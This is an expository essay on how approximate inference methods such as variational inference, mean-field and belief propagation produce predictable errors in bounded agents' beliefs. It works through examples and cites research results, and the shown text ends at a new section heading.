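# How approximate inference distorts the beliefs and choices of bounded agents

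## Why a bounded agent must approximate, and what counts as a systematic error

Approximate inference replaces the exact answer of probability theory with one that is easier to compute. Statisticians and engineers use it daily, and many cognitive scientists think that brains do too, because the exact answer usually takes too much computation. A *bounded agent* is anything that acts on beliefs and has limited time and memory for forming them, such as a person, a robot, or a language model that carries out tasks on the web. Such an agent makes mistakes that an unlimited reasoner with the same evidence would avoid. Some of these mistakes are haphazard. Others, called *structured errors*, go in the same direction every time, so someone who knows the method and the problem can predict them. For example, they might predict that the agent will be overconfident, or that it will keep one explanation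 and drop its rivals. Structured errors deserve separate study because they don't average out over repeated judgments, and because an agent that acts on them will make mistakes in a regular pattern.

### Bayes' rule and its expensive sum

The exact answer comes from Bayes' rule. An agent begins with a *prior*, the probability p(h) of each hypothesis h before the evidence. The *likelihood* p(e | h) is the probability of the evidence e if h is true. The *posterior* is the probability of h once the evidence is in:

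p(h | e) = p(e | h) p(h) / Σ p(e | h′) p(h′), where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′.

Suppose a car will not start on a cold morning, when the probability of a flat battery is 0.1. A car with a flat battery fails to start 90% of the time, and a car with a good one fails 5% of the time. The probability that the battery is flat and the car fails to start is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that the battery is good and the car fails to start is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The total probability of failing to start is 0.135, so the posterior probability of a flat battery is 0.09 / 0.135, or two in three.

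The products are easy to compute, but the denominator, the *normalising sum*, is harder. It had two terms here because there was one unknown with two values, and each additional two-valued unknown doubles the number of terms. A mechanic who considers thirty parts, each sound or faulty, has to sum over 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion. A hundred parts give about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a machine that adds a billion terms a second would take some 40 trillion years to sum them.

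Structure can prevent the doubling. If each part affects only the next one in a chain, the mechanic can sum out one part at a time, and thirty small sums replace a sum of a billion terms. A *Bayesian network* records this kind of structure in a diagram, with an arrow into each variable from the variables it directly depends on (its parents), and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. *Treewidth* measures how far the diagram is from a simple tree once the parents of each variable are linked to each other. The running time of the standard exact algorithm grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network, so even a large problem can be solved quickly if its network is sparse and tree-like.

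### What the hardness results rule out

No reorganisation of the sum will make exact inference fast in every network, unless P = NP. Gregory Cooper proved this in 1990. As Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), the idea is that a network can encode satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a fair coin flip. Each clause of the formula gets a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy the clause, and a chain of further nodes ends in one that is true exactly when all the clauses are. The probability that this last node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^n, for n variables, so it is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast method for exact inference would therefore be a fast method for SAT, and through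 SAT for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Problems at least this hard are called *NP-hard*, and most complexity theorists believe that no algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, whether the estimate must lie within a fixed distance ε of the true value or within a factor of 1 + ε. We can see why by adding one more fair coin to the coin network as a switch. When the switch is on, an evidence node is true exactly when the other coins solve the formula; when it is off, the node is true exactly when the other coins all land heads. If the formula has N solutions, the probability that the switch is on, given that the evidence node is true, is N / (N + 1). This is zero if there is no solution and at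 least one half otherwise, so an estimate within 0.2 of the true probability is enough to solve SAT.

Approximation is also hard for randomised algorithms, unless they can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Both constructions, however, depend on nodes that follow from their parents with certainty, and Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, tie the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Where a variable's probabilities do not vary too steeply with the values of its parents, they found a randomised algorithm that reaches a good relative approximation in polynomial time. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes approximation hard. The algorithm is therefore of little help to an agent that reasons about locks, contracts or computer programs, where consequences are usually near-certain.

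Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, applies these results to Bayesian models of the mind. Cognitive scientists who use such models tend to answer the charge of intractability by saying that the brain merely approximates. The letter argues that approximation alone does not make the problem tractable. Its example is finding the most probable explanation, the joint setting of all the hypotheses that has the highest probability given the evidence. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a setting whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability reaches any chosen threshold between 0 and 1. Yet modellers write approximate programs that run fast and do well. The letter's explanation is that these programs do well only on inputs for which the problem was already tractable, such as networks of low treewidth.

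These theorems concern the worst case, which an agent may seldom face. If P ≠ NP, any agent that answers every question quickly will answer some of them badly, whatever its method. The theorems don't establish how often this happens or in which direction the answers err. Both depend on whether the method fits a simpler distribution, passes messages between variables, draws samples or trains a network to approximate the posterior.

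The stronger claim that low treewidth is necessary for efficient inference, as well as sufficient, was proved under an assumption that has recently been refuted. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no algorithm could handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables to a clause, takes at least c^n steps for some constant c greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the ETH with an AI-generated algorithm whose running time, 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), is below every such bound for large enough n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, found by a Claude model.

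The refutation removes the premise of the 2010 theorem but leaves its conclusion undecided. Lance Fortnow makes the general point in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, had reached a similar conclusion about treewidth for binary variables from a different premise, a combinatorial hypothesis of 1994. Theorists have also begun to derive lower bounds from weaker assumptions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many lower bounds survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not refute. Their framework covers counting solutions, which is closely related to computing the normalising sum. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time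 Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers bounds in terms of treewidth for several graph problems from another standard assumption.

The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on ETH. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag had noted that a 3-SAT algorithm could be faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, which would contradict ETH without threatening P ≠ NP. The discovery also does not help bounded agents in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the published parameters that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

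### Noise, approximation and misspecification

A belief can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with computing power. Let q be the probability that an agent reports, E[q] the average of its reports over many runs of the same method on the same evidence, p the exact posterior under the agent's own model, and r the posterior that the same evidence would yield under a correct model. Then

q − r = (q − E[q]) + (E[q] − p) + (p − r).

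The terms on the right are random noise, approximation error and *misspecification* error, which arises when the truth lies outside the set of models the agent can represent.

In the car example, a driver who draws a handful of random scenarios and counts flat batteries might get 0.6 one time and 0.75 the next, which is noise. A driver whose shortcut always overstates the probability of the leading explanation has an approximation error. If thieves have been siphoning petrol in the street, so that cars with good batteries fail to start 40% of the time, the correct posterior for a flat battery is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2. A driver who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a model that omits the thefts still gets 2/3.

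More evidence does not always improve an agent's forecasts. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that watches coin flips and is certain that they are independent, with some fixed but unknown bias. If it starts with all biases equally likely, exact updating gives Laplace's rule, under which the next flip after h heads in n flips is heads with probability (h + 1) / (n + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the agent's forecast converges to one half, which misses the pattern but does little harm. If they instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), then after those fifteen flips the agent gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and the next sixteen flips are heads. Its forecast swings back and forth forever, and at the end of every run it favours the outcome that will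 not appear in the next run.

The essay argues that misspecification is unavoidable because no agent can contain a perfect model of a world more complex than itself. This is hard to dispute, though a false model can be good enough, as the alternating coin shows. A false model can also keep an agent in a stable pattern of mistaken behaviour, which economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Extra computation reduces approximation error, but correcting misspecification requires a wider set of hypotheses.

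Noise has a cheaper cure, and the *bias-variance decomposition* states its limits. The expected squared distance between the report and the exact posterior is

E[(q − p)²] = (E[q] − p)² + Var(q).

The squared term on the right is the square of the *bias*, and Var(q), the *variance*, measures the scatter of the reports around their own average. If the agent runs its method K times independently and averages the results, the variance falls to Var(q)/K. The bias does not change, because the average of many reports has the same expected value as a single one. Suppose p = 0.667 and a method's reports average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one run is 0.167. Averaging a hundred runs reduces it only to 0.134, and nearly all of that is bias. Agents that share a method also share its bias, so their agreement is no sign of accuracy. A deterministic method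 has no variance, so running it again gives the agent no new information.

An error is structured when an analyst can derive its direction from the method and the features of the problem, without first computing the exact answer. This is a stricter requirement than bias, because a biased method might overshoot on one problem and undershoot on the next for no reason anyone could give beforehand. It is also more useful, because no one can feasibly compute the exact answer.

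### How to measure a wrong belief

A belief over many hypotheses can be wrong in many ways, and the choice of yardstick matters. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between distributions a and b is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) log [a(x) / b(x)].

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With p as the exact posterior and q as the approximation, *forward KL*, KL(p‖q), averages over p, so it is large when q gives little probability to something likely under p. *Reverse KL*, KL(q‖p), averages over q, so it is large when q puts probability where p has little. *Total variation distance* is symmetric. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome.

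Suppose the posterior probabilities of three hypotheses are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One approximation keeps the first hypothesis but gives the second almost no probability. Another gives all three equal probability.

| Approximation q | Forward KL(p‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

(The logarithms are natural.) The even spread scores much better on forward KL and total variation. The lopsided belief scores better on reverse KL, although it nearly discards a hypothesis with a 49% chance of being true. We can therefore predict, before running it, that a method that minimises reverse KL will tend to leave out plausible hypotheses. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal compare the beliefs of language models with exact Bayesian calculations. They chose forward KL because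 they consider it worse, in scientific work, to discard a plausible hypothesis too early than to keep an implausible one too long.

All of these distances require the exact posterior, but two weaker tests, *calibration* and *coherence*, do not. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true. Checking this requires a record of outcomes, and an agent can pass by quoting base rates and ignoring the evidence in each case. An agent is coherent if its probabilities together obey the laws of probability, which one can check before any outcome is known.

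An agent with incoherent beliefs is vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another, when exactly one of them must occur. It would then consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the first occurs, and 0.50 a fair price for the same ticket on the second. If it buys both, it spends 1.10 and collects 1 whichever outcome occurs, so it always loses 0.10. Filbry and colleagues note that stated beliefs are vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if they break an axiom of probability.

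Coherence is a weak requirement, however. Both approximations in the table are coherent, so a bookmaker could exploit them only by knowing more than the agent does. Someone who does know more can profit from a coherent agent whose model is wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives another example, in which an agent named Bob faces two yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, and a gambler who can predict his answers chooses which one to ask. Bob wins 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, so he values the bet at 0.05. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the gambler asks one that he will get wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 0.475 a round. Bob's probabilities obey every axiom, but his model omits the possibility that the choice of question depends on his own mistakes.

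## How variational approximation drops peaks and correlations

*Variational inference* avoids the normalising sum by searching for a simple distribution that resembles the posterior. The user chooses a family of easy-to-handle distributions, such as the Gaussians (bell curves), and a program adjusts the parameters to find the member that fits best. This replaces integration with optimisation. Han and Yang (2019) point out in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes* that this can be orders of magnitude faster than drawing samples. But the posterior usually has features that no member of the family shares. Which features the fit loses depends on the family and the measure of fit, so an analyst can often predict the error.

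### The evidence lower bound

A program cannot compare its candidates with the posterior directly, because nobody has computed the posterior. It can compute the product p(e | h) p(h) for any single hypothesis, however, and that turns out to be enough. Write p(e, h) for this product and p(e) for the normalising sum, which statisticians call the *evidence*. For any distribution q over the hypotheses,

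log p(e) = log Σ q(h) [p(e, h) / q(h)] ≥ Σ q(h) log [p(e, h) / q(h)] = L(q).

The middle step is Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. L(q) is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Because p(e, h) = p(h | e) p(e), the gap between the two sides is

log p(e) − L(q) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h | e)],

and this is the reverse KL divergence between q and the exact posterior. Since log p(e) is the same for every q, any change that raises the ELBO lowers reverse KL by the same amount. The program can therefore find the member of the family with the smallest reverse KL without knowing either the posterior or the evidence.

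In the example of the car that will not start, the evidence is 0.135, and its logarithm is −2.002. If the driver believes the probability of a flat battery is one half, the ELBO is −2.061. It is 0.059 below the log evidence, and this gap is the reverse KL between the driver's belief and the exact posterior of two in three.

Forward KL has no such shortcut, because it averages over the exact posterior. Reverse KL is the usual choice mainly because a computer can minimise it, so its wide use doesn't show that its errors are less harmful.

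### Keeping one peak of two

Suppose a hiker has taken one of two branches at a fork in a path, and the evidence favours neither. Her position x is 4 km west or 4 km east of the fork, give or take a kilometre. The posterior is then an equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), where N(m, v) is the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The approximating family contains only single Gaussians, so no member has two peaks.

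The approximation q = N(4, 1) is centered on the eastern peak. Almost everywhere q has probability, the western peak adds almost nothing to p(x), so p(x) is about half of q(x) and reverse KL is about ln 2, or 0.69. The distance between the peaks hardly matters, since reverse KL would still be ln 2 if the hiker could be 40 km away in either direction and q covered only one of them. A Gaussian that covered both peaks would have to put probability in the valley between them, where p is tiny and log [q(x) / p(x)] is large.

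The Gaussian that minimises forward KL, by contrast, matches the mean and variance of p, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + 4² = 17. Its density peaks at the fork, where it is over 700 times the true density.

| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Probability that she went west | Probability that she is within 2 km of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 0.69 | 15.3 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |
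| N(0, 17) | 2.10 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A rescuer who relied on the first fit would put the odds against the western path at more than 30,000 to 1, although the evidence gives that path a probability of one half. A rescuer who relied on the second fit would spend over a third of the search near the fork, where the hiker almost certainly isn't.

More generally, if a fit keeps only one well-separated Gaussian peak, with a share w of the probability, its reverse KL divergence is about −ln w. The best fit therefore keeps the largest peak, but a program that improves its fit in small steps may never find it. In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul (2024) fitted a Gaussian of unit variance to an equal mixture like the hiker's and tracked the reverse KL divergence as the Gaussian's centre moved. With peaks at −1 and 1,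 the midpoint gives the best fit. With peaks at −10 and 10, the midpoint is a local maximum of the divergence, so the fit moves away from it towards one peak or the other.

The peak that the fit keeps then depends on where the search starts. If the peaks held 0.9 and 0.1 of the probability, a search that started beside the smaller one would end there, with a divergence of 2.3 instead of 0.1. Averaging searches from random starting points would recover both peaks, but their weights would depend on where the searches started rather than on how probable the peaks are.

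### A scale from one divergence to the other

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, puts reverse and forward KL on a single scale, the *alpha-divergences*. For distributions that each sum to one,

D_α(p‖q) = [1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx] / [α(1 − α)].

The α-divergence becomes reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1. When α is 0 or less, the divergence is *zero-forcing*, meaning the approximation q must be zero wherever the target p is zero, even if that excludes a large part of p. When α is 1 or more, q must be positive wherever p is. Between 0 and 1, the fit can represent several peaks but tends to ignore those far from the bulk of the probability. Minka fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a low, wide one. As α rose, the best fit moved smoothly from covering one peak to covering the whole distribution, mostly near α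 = 0.5. At strongly negative α, the fit kept the peak with more total probability, which need not be the taller one.

Minka also says that if p is a plateau made of 100 identical Gaussians in a row, a zero-forcing fit will be only as wide as one of them. This is right when α is well below zero. If each component has variance 1, the divergence is infinite unless the fitted variance is below 1 + 1/|α|, however long the plateau. At α = 0, which is reverse KL, that limit disappears and the fitted Gaussian spreads along the plateau. A reverse-KL fit stays on one peak because the probability between peaks is low, and the plateau has no such gap. The fit is therefore less likely to drop alternatives that shade into one another than sharply distinct ones.

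### Treating linked unknowns as independent

The *mean-field approximation*, a restriction even more common than the single Gaussian, uses only distributions of the form q₁(x₁) q₂(x₂) ⋯ qₙ(xₙ), in which the unknowns are all independent. The number of parameters then grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, which makes very large problems manageable.

In Minka's smallest example, a variable x equals 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A second variable y always equals x, so it adds no information, and the belief about x should stay at 3/4. But an approximation that treats x and y as independent and leaves either one uncertain gives some probability to their being different. This is impossible under the true distribution, so reverse KL is infinite. Only two independent approximations have finite reverse KL. One is certain that both variables are 0, with a reverse KL of ln 4, and the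 other is certain that both are 1, with a reverse KL of ln (4/3). The second value is smaller, so adding a redundant copy turns a probability of 3/4 into certainty. Minimizing any α-divergence with α up to 1/2 gives the same result. Minimizing forward KL keeps the right probability for x, but gives a probability of 3/8 to the impossible case in which x and y differ.

With a strong but imperfect link the error is milder and we can calculate it exactly. Suppose a ship sights two boats and measures the distance between them well, but is unsure of its own position. The posterior for the boats' positions x₁ and x₂ along a line is a Gaussian in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the variances of a mean-field Gaussian with the correct means. Then

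KL(q‖p) = ½ [ψ₁Λ₁₁ + ψ₂Λ₂₂ − ln ψ₁ − ln ψ₂] + constant,

where Λ, the *precision matrix*, is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Setting the derivative with respect to ψ₁ to zero gives ψ₁ = 1/Λ₁₁. For two unknowns with unit variance and correlation ρ, Λ₁₁ = 1/(1 − ρ²), so

ψ₁ = ψ₂ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The fit gives the first boat's position the variance it would have if we knew exactly where the second boat was. We don't know that, so a nominal 95% interval built from the fit would contain the first boat's true position only about 61% of the time.

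The fit understates some uncertainties and overstates others. The direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2 measures where the pair of boats is, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 measures how far apart they are. Their true variances are 1 + ρ = 1.9 and 1 − ρ = 0.1, but the fitted distribution has a variance of 0.19 in every direction. It therefore understates the variance of the pair's location tenfold and overstates the variance of their separation 1.9-fold. An agent that acted on the fit would be too bold in choices that depend on the location and too cautious in choices that depend on the separation.

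### What a factorised fit can preserve

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove the general form of the first result. A mean-field Gaussian fitted to a correlated Gaussian by minimising reverse KL never overstates the variance of any unknown, and it understates at least one of these variances. It also understates the *entropy*, a measure of the total uncertainty about all the unknowns.

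These two errors can differ greatly in size. Narrowing each unknown's variance lowers the entropy, but ignoring the correlations between unknowns raises it, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose every pair of unknowns has a correlation of 0.9. The fit understates the entropy by 0.42 per unknown when there are two unknowns but by only 0.03 when there are a hundred, even though each fitted variance is then about a tenth of the true one. Mean-field may therefore be excellent for estimating the energy of a large system but badly wrong for putting an error bar on one quantity.

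Changing the divergence doesn't remove the conflict. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, consider three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each unknown, the precision of each unknown (the diagonal of Λ), and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. They prove that if the true covariance matrix has any non-zero correlations, a factorised fit can match at most one of the three. The theorem doesn't assume that either distribution is Gaussian, and it holds however one chooses the fit. In the example of the boats, each divergence gets a different column right:

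| Fit | Variance of each unknown | Precision of each unknown | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.04 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 1/2 | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For Gaussian posteriors, they also prove that the fitted variances grow steadily as α goes from 0 to 1. Some α in between always matches the determinant, but its value depends on the number of unknowns and their correlations, so nobody can choose it in advance. The order is less reliable for non-Gaussian posteriors. In tests on six models, the fitted entropies followed the predicted order in all six, but the individual variances did so in only three.

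Variational approximation recovers the centre of a distribution much better than its width. Margossian and Saul (2024) prove that reverse KL recovers the mean exactly, even with a mean-field fit, if the posterior is symmetric about a point and its logarithm is concave, which rules out separated peaks. If the posterior also has elliptical contours and the family allows correlations, the fit recovers every correlation too. Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference*, extend these guarantees to other divergences and to posteriors with heavy tails, provided that there is a single peak. If the posterior is symmetric in only some of its unknowns, the guarantees hold for those. Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026), in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, describe in general which symmetries guarantee the recovery of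 which statistics. These results do not guarantee the correct width, and Margossian and colleagues note that the overall scale of the covariance matrix may be arbitrarily too small or too large.

Real posteriors are often lopsided, and then variational inference can get even the centre wrong. Margossian and Saul tested it on a model of educational data from eight schools. With the unknowns written in the usual way, the posterior is highly asymmetric, and the average error in the fitted means was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. The error was only 0.004 when they used an equivalent version of the model whose posterior has a shape that is easier to approximate. The accuracy of a variational belief therefore depends partly on how the model is written.

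More data makes posteriors less lopsided, because in regular models they become nearly Gaussian as observations accumulate, but mean-field still underestimates their width. If two unknowns keep a correlation of 0.9 as both variances shrink, the fitted variances remain 0.19 times the true ones. Han and Yang prove that in a broad class of models the mean-field centre is as efficient an estimate as maximum likelihood, but mean-field understates the uncertainty. They find that the shortfall is worse when the model has hidden variables attached to each observation, since mean-field also removes the dependence between those variables and the main parameters.

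### Underconfident on familiar data

These results support the usual summary that mean-field is overconfident, but they concern the unknowns inside a model. An agent often cares more about predictions, and a prediction may depend on a combination of unknowns whose uncertainty mean-field overestimates. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, work out when this happens in linear regression.

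In their model, an outcome y is a weighted sum of input features plus Gaussian noise with known variance σ². The P weights are unknown, and the prior makes them independent with the same variance 1/λ. The data are generated by this model, with inputs centred on zero. The exact posterior is then Gaussian and the mean-field approximation has the correct means, so exact and mean-field inference make the same predictions and differ only in the uncertainty they attach to them.

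Suppose there are two weights, each with a prior variance of 1.9, and the second feature is the negative of the first in every training example. The data then constrain the difference between the weights but not their sum. If the data reduce the variance along the difference direction to 0.1, the posterior has unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the same as for the boats. For a new input like the training inputs, the mean-field approximation overstates the predictive variance by a factor of 1.9. For an input whose two features are equal, which is unlike anything in the data, it understates the variance by a factor of 10.

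Odgers and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. Along the principal directions of the exact posterior, which are the perpendicular axes along which its uncertainty is uncorrelated, the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance averages exactly one. Here the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. If mean-field understates the variance in some directions, it must therefore overstate it in others. In the direction in which the training inputs vary most, its predictive variance is always at least as large as the exact one. If test inputs are equally likely to come from every direction, mean-field is overconfident on average, as it is usually described. But their main theorem is that if test inputs follow the distribution of the training inputs, mean-field's average predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one.

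The proof compares predictive variances averaged over the N training inputs. The exact average is (σ²/N)(P − λV), where V is the total variance of the weights. The mean-field average has the same form, with the mean-field total in place of V. Mean-field understates that total, so it subtracts less and gets a larger predictive variance. Its overconfidence about the weights therefore makes it underconfident, on average, about predictions at the training inputs. The excess variance is proportional to λ, so it is negligible when the prior is weak and the data inform every direction well. The result holds only on average, so mean-field may not be underconfident at every training input.

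The excess variance can be severe when there are many weights and the data vary in only one direction. The fitted precision of each weight is the prior precision plus that weight's share of the information in the data. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the exact variance in that direction to 0.01. With two equally informative features, the mean-field variance is 0.02. With 1,024 features sharing the same information, it is 0.91, as if the agent had learned almost nothing. Odgers and colleagues state that in the limit of infinitely many features, the predictive variance returns to its prior value. This requires each feature to shrink as their number grows, so that the total information stays fixed. If the features keep their size, the mean-field variance stays below the prior variance, but its ratio to the exact variance keeps growing.

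These theorems offer an explanation of the *cold posterior effect*. Wenzel and colleagues described this effect in 2020, when they reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better if one sharpens their approximate posterior. Sharpening means raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. In the linear model, this multiplies every mean-field variance by T. In the two-weight example, T = 0.53 would correct the uncertainty on familiar inputs, but the unfamiliar direction needs T = 10, so no single temperature corrects both. On several standard regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 brought mean-field closest to exact inference on the training data and on similar test data. Test data outside the training range needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

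Other researchers have attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, or to a wrong prior or likelihood. The linear model has none of these, so approximation alone can produce the effect. How much approximation contributes in large neural networks remains open. The direct evidence is a comparison of two small networks trained on a one-dimensional curve, in which the wider network's predictions were less certain in the region covered by the training data.

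### Too sure between clusters of data

Mean-field approximation can make neural networks overconfident in the gaps between observations. A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and its predictions should become less certain where it has seen no data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer on two separate clusters of points. Two trusted reference methods gave nearly identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, but the mean-field network was as confident between the clusters as near the data.

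They prove that for such networks, with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values by zero), no mean-field Gaussian can do much better. Suppose two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of the origin. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of the prediction is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same bound holds on certain lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the network is nearly certain at both clusters, it must be nearly certain in between. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot help, because the bound holds for every mean-field Gaussian.

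The missing correlations explain most of this. With the first layer fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the output weights are independent, the output's variance is a sum of terms that each curve upwards as the input moves along a line, so it cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms, which could cancel the variance at the data and leave it high in the gap. A further argument bounds the variance that comes from the first layer. *Monte Carlo dropout*, a popular alternative that randomly switches off units, has a similar limit. If it does not switch off inputs, the variance at a point between two others never exceeds the larger of their variances.

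The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two or more hidden layers can come as close as one likes to any continuous pattern of means and variances, but training often fails to find the good solutions. In their tests, the predicted standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers didn't help. The overestimate at the clusters matches what Odgers and colleagues later proved for linear regression. When Foong's team started a network at a solution with the right uncertainty and continued maximising the ELBO, the uncertainty in the gap disappeared, so the objective is part of the cause. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents a more favourable view of depth, reporting a three-layer mean-field network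 with substantial uncertainty between clusters, though less than a reference method gives.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that mean-field inference performs well on a standard set of regression benchmarks but can fail catastrophically when they are modified to test predictions in gaps in the training data.

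The failure matters most when an agent uses its own uncertainty to decide what to learn next. Foong and colleagues trained each method on five labelled examples from a dataset on naval propulsion, then added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example where the method's predictions were least certain. They compared the final prediction errors with the errors when examples were chosen at random. Always predicting the average would give an error near 1.

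| Method | One hidden layer: chosen | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen | Four hidden layers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference (infinitely wide network) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error to about a third. The mean-field network with one hidden layer did far worse than chance. It selected many examples from the outer clusters of the dataset and none from the clusters nearest the centre, where it underestimated its uncertainty.

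## How message passing in loops counts evidence twice

Mean-field approximation errs because it ignores the links between unknown variables. *Belief propagation*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in the 1980s, keeps them. Linked variables exchange summaries of the evidence, called messages, and the belief about each variable combines the messages that reach it. These beliefs are exact if the links form a tree, in which only one path joins any two variables. If some links form a loop, a message can travel around it back to the variable where it began, and the algorithm then counts the same evidence again.

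### Messages on a tree

Suppose that every variable is either +1 or −1 and that their joint probability is

p(x) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_i x_i),

where the first sum runs over the linked pairs. A positive *coupling* J_ij makes variables i and j tend to agree. The *field* h_i is evidence about variable i alone. Beliefs and messages are easiest to handle as half log-odds: a belief of B means a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2B)) that the variable is +1. A field of 0.2 by itself therefore gives a probability of 59.9%.

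For such variables the algorithm takes a simple form, which Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, write out:

1. Set every message to zero.
2. For each variable i and neighbour j, add the field of i to the messages that reach i from all its neighbours except j. Call the total T.
3. Send j the message M = artanh(tanh J_ij × tanh T). It is weaker than T because i and j do not always agree.
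4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the messages stop changing. The belief about i is then its field plus all the messages that reach it.

In a chain A–B–C with couplings of 1 and a field of 0.2 on A, the message from A to B is 0.151, which gives B a probability of 57.5%. The message from B to C is 0.115, which gives C a probability of 55.7%. B sends no evidence back to A, because step 2 excludes A's own message and B has no other evidence. A stays at 59.9%, and all three probabilities are exact.

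The exclusion in step 2 is enough to prevent double counting on any tree. Cutting the link between i and j splits the tree in two, and the message from i to j summarises all the evidence on i's side of the cut. Messages reaching a variable from different neighbours therefore come from parts of the tree that share no evidence. These parts are independent given the variable's value, so adding the messages' log-odds follows Bayes' rule. The algorithm finishes once messages have crossed the tree.

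### Evidence that returns to its source

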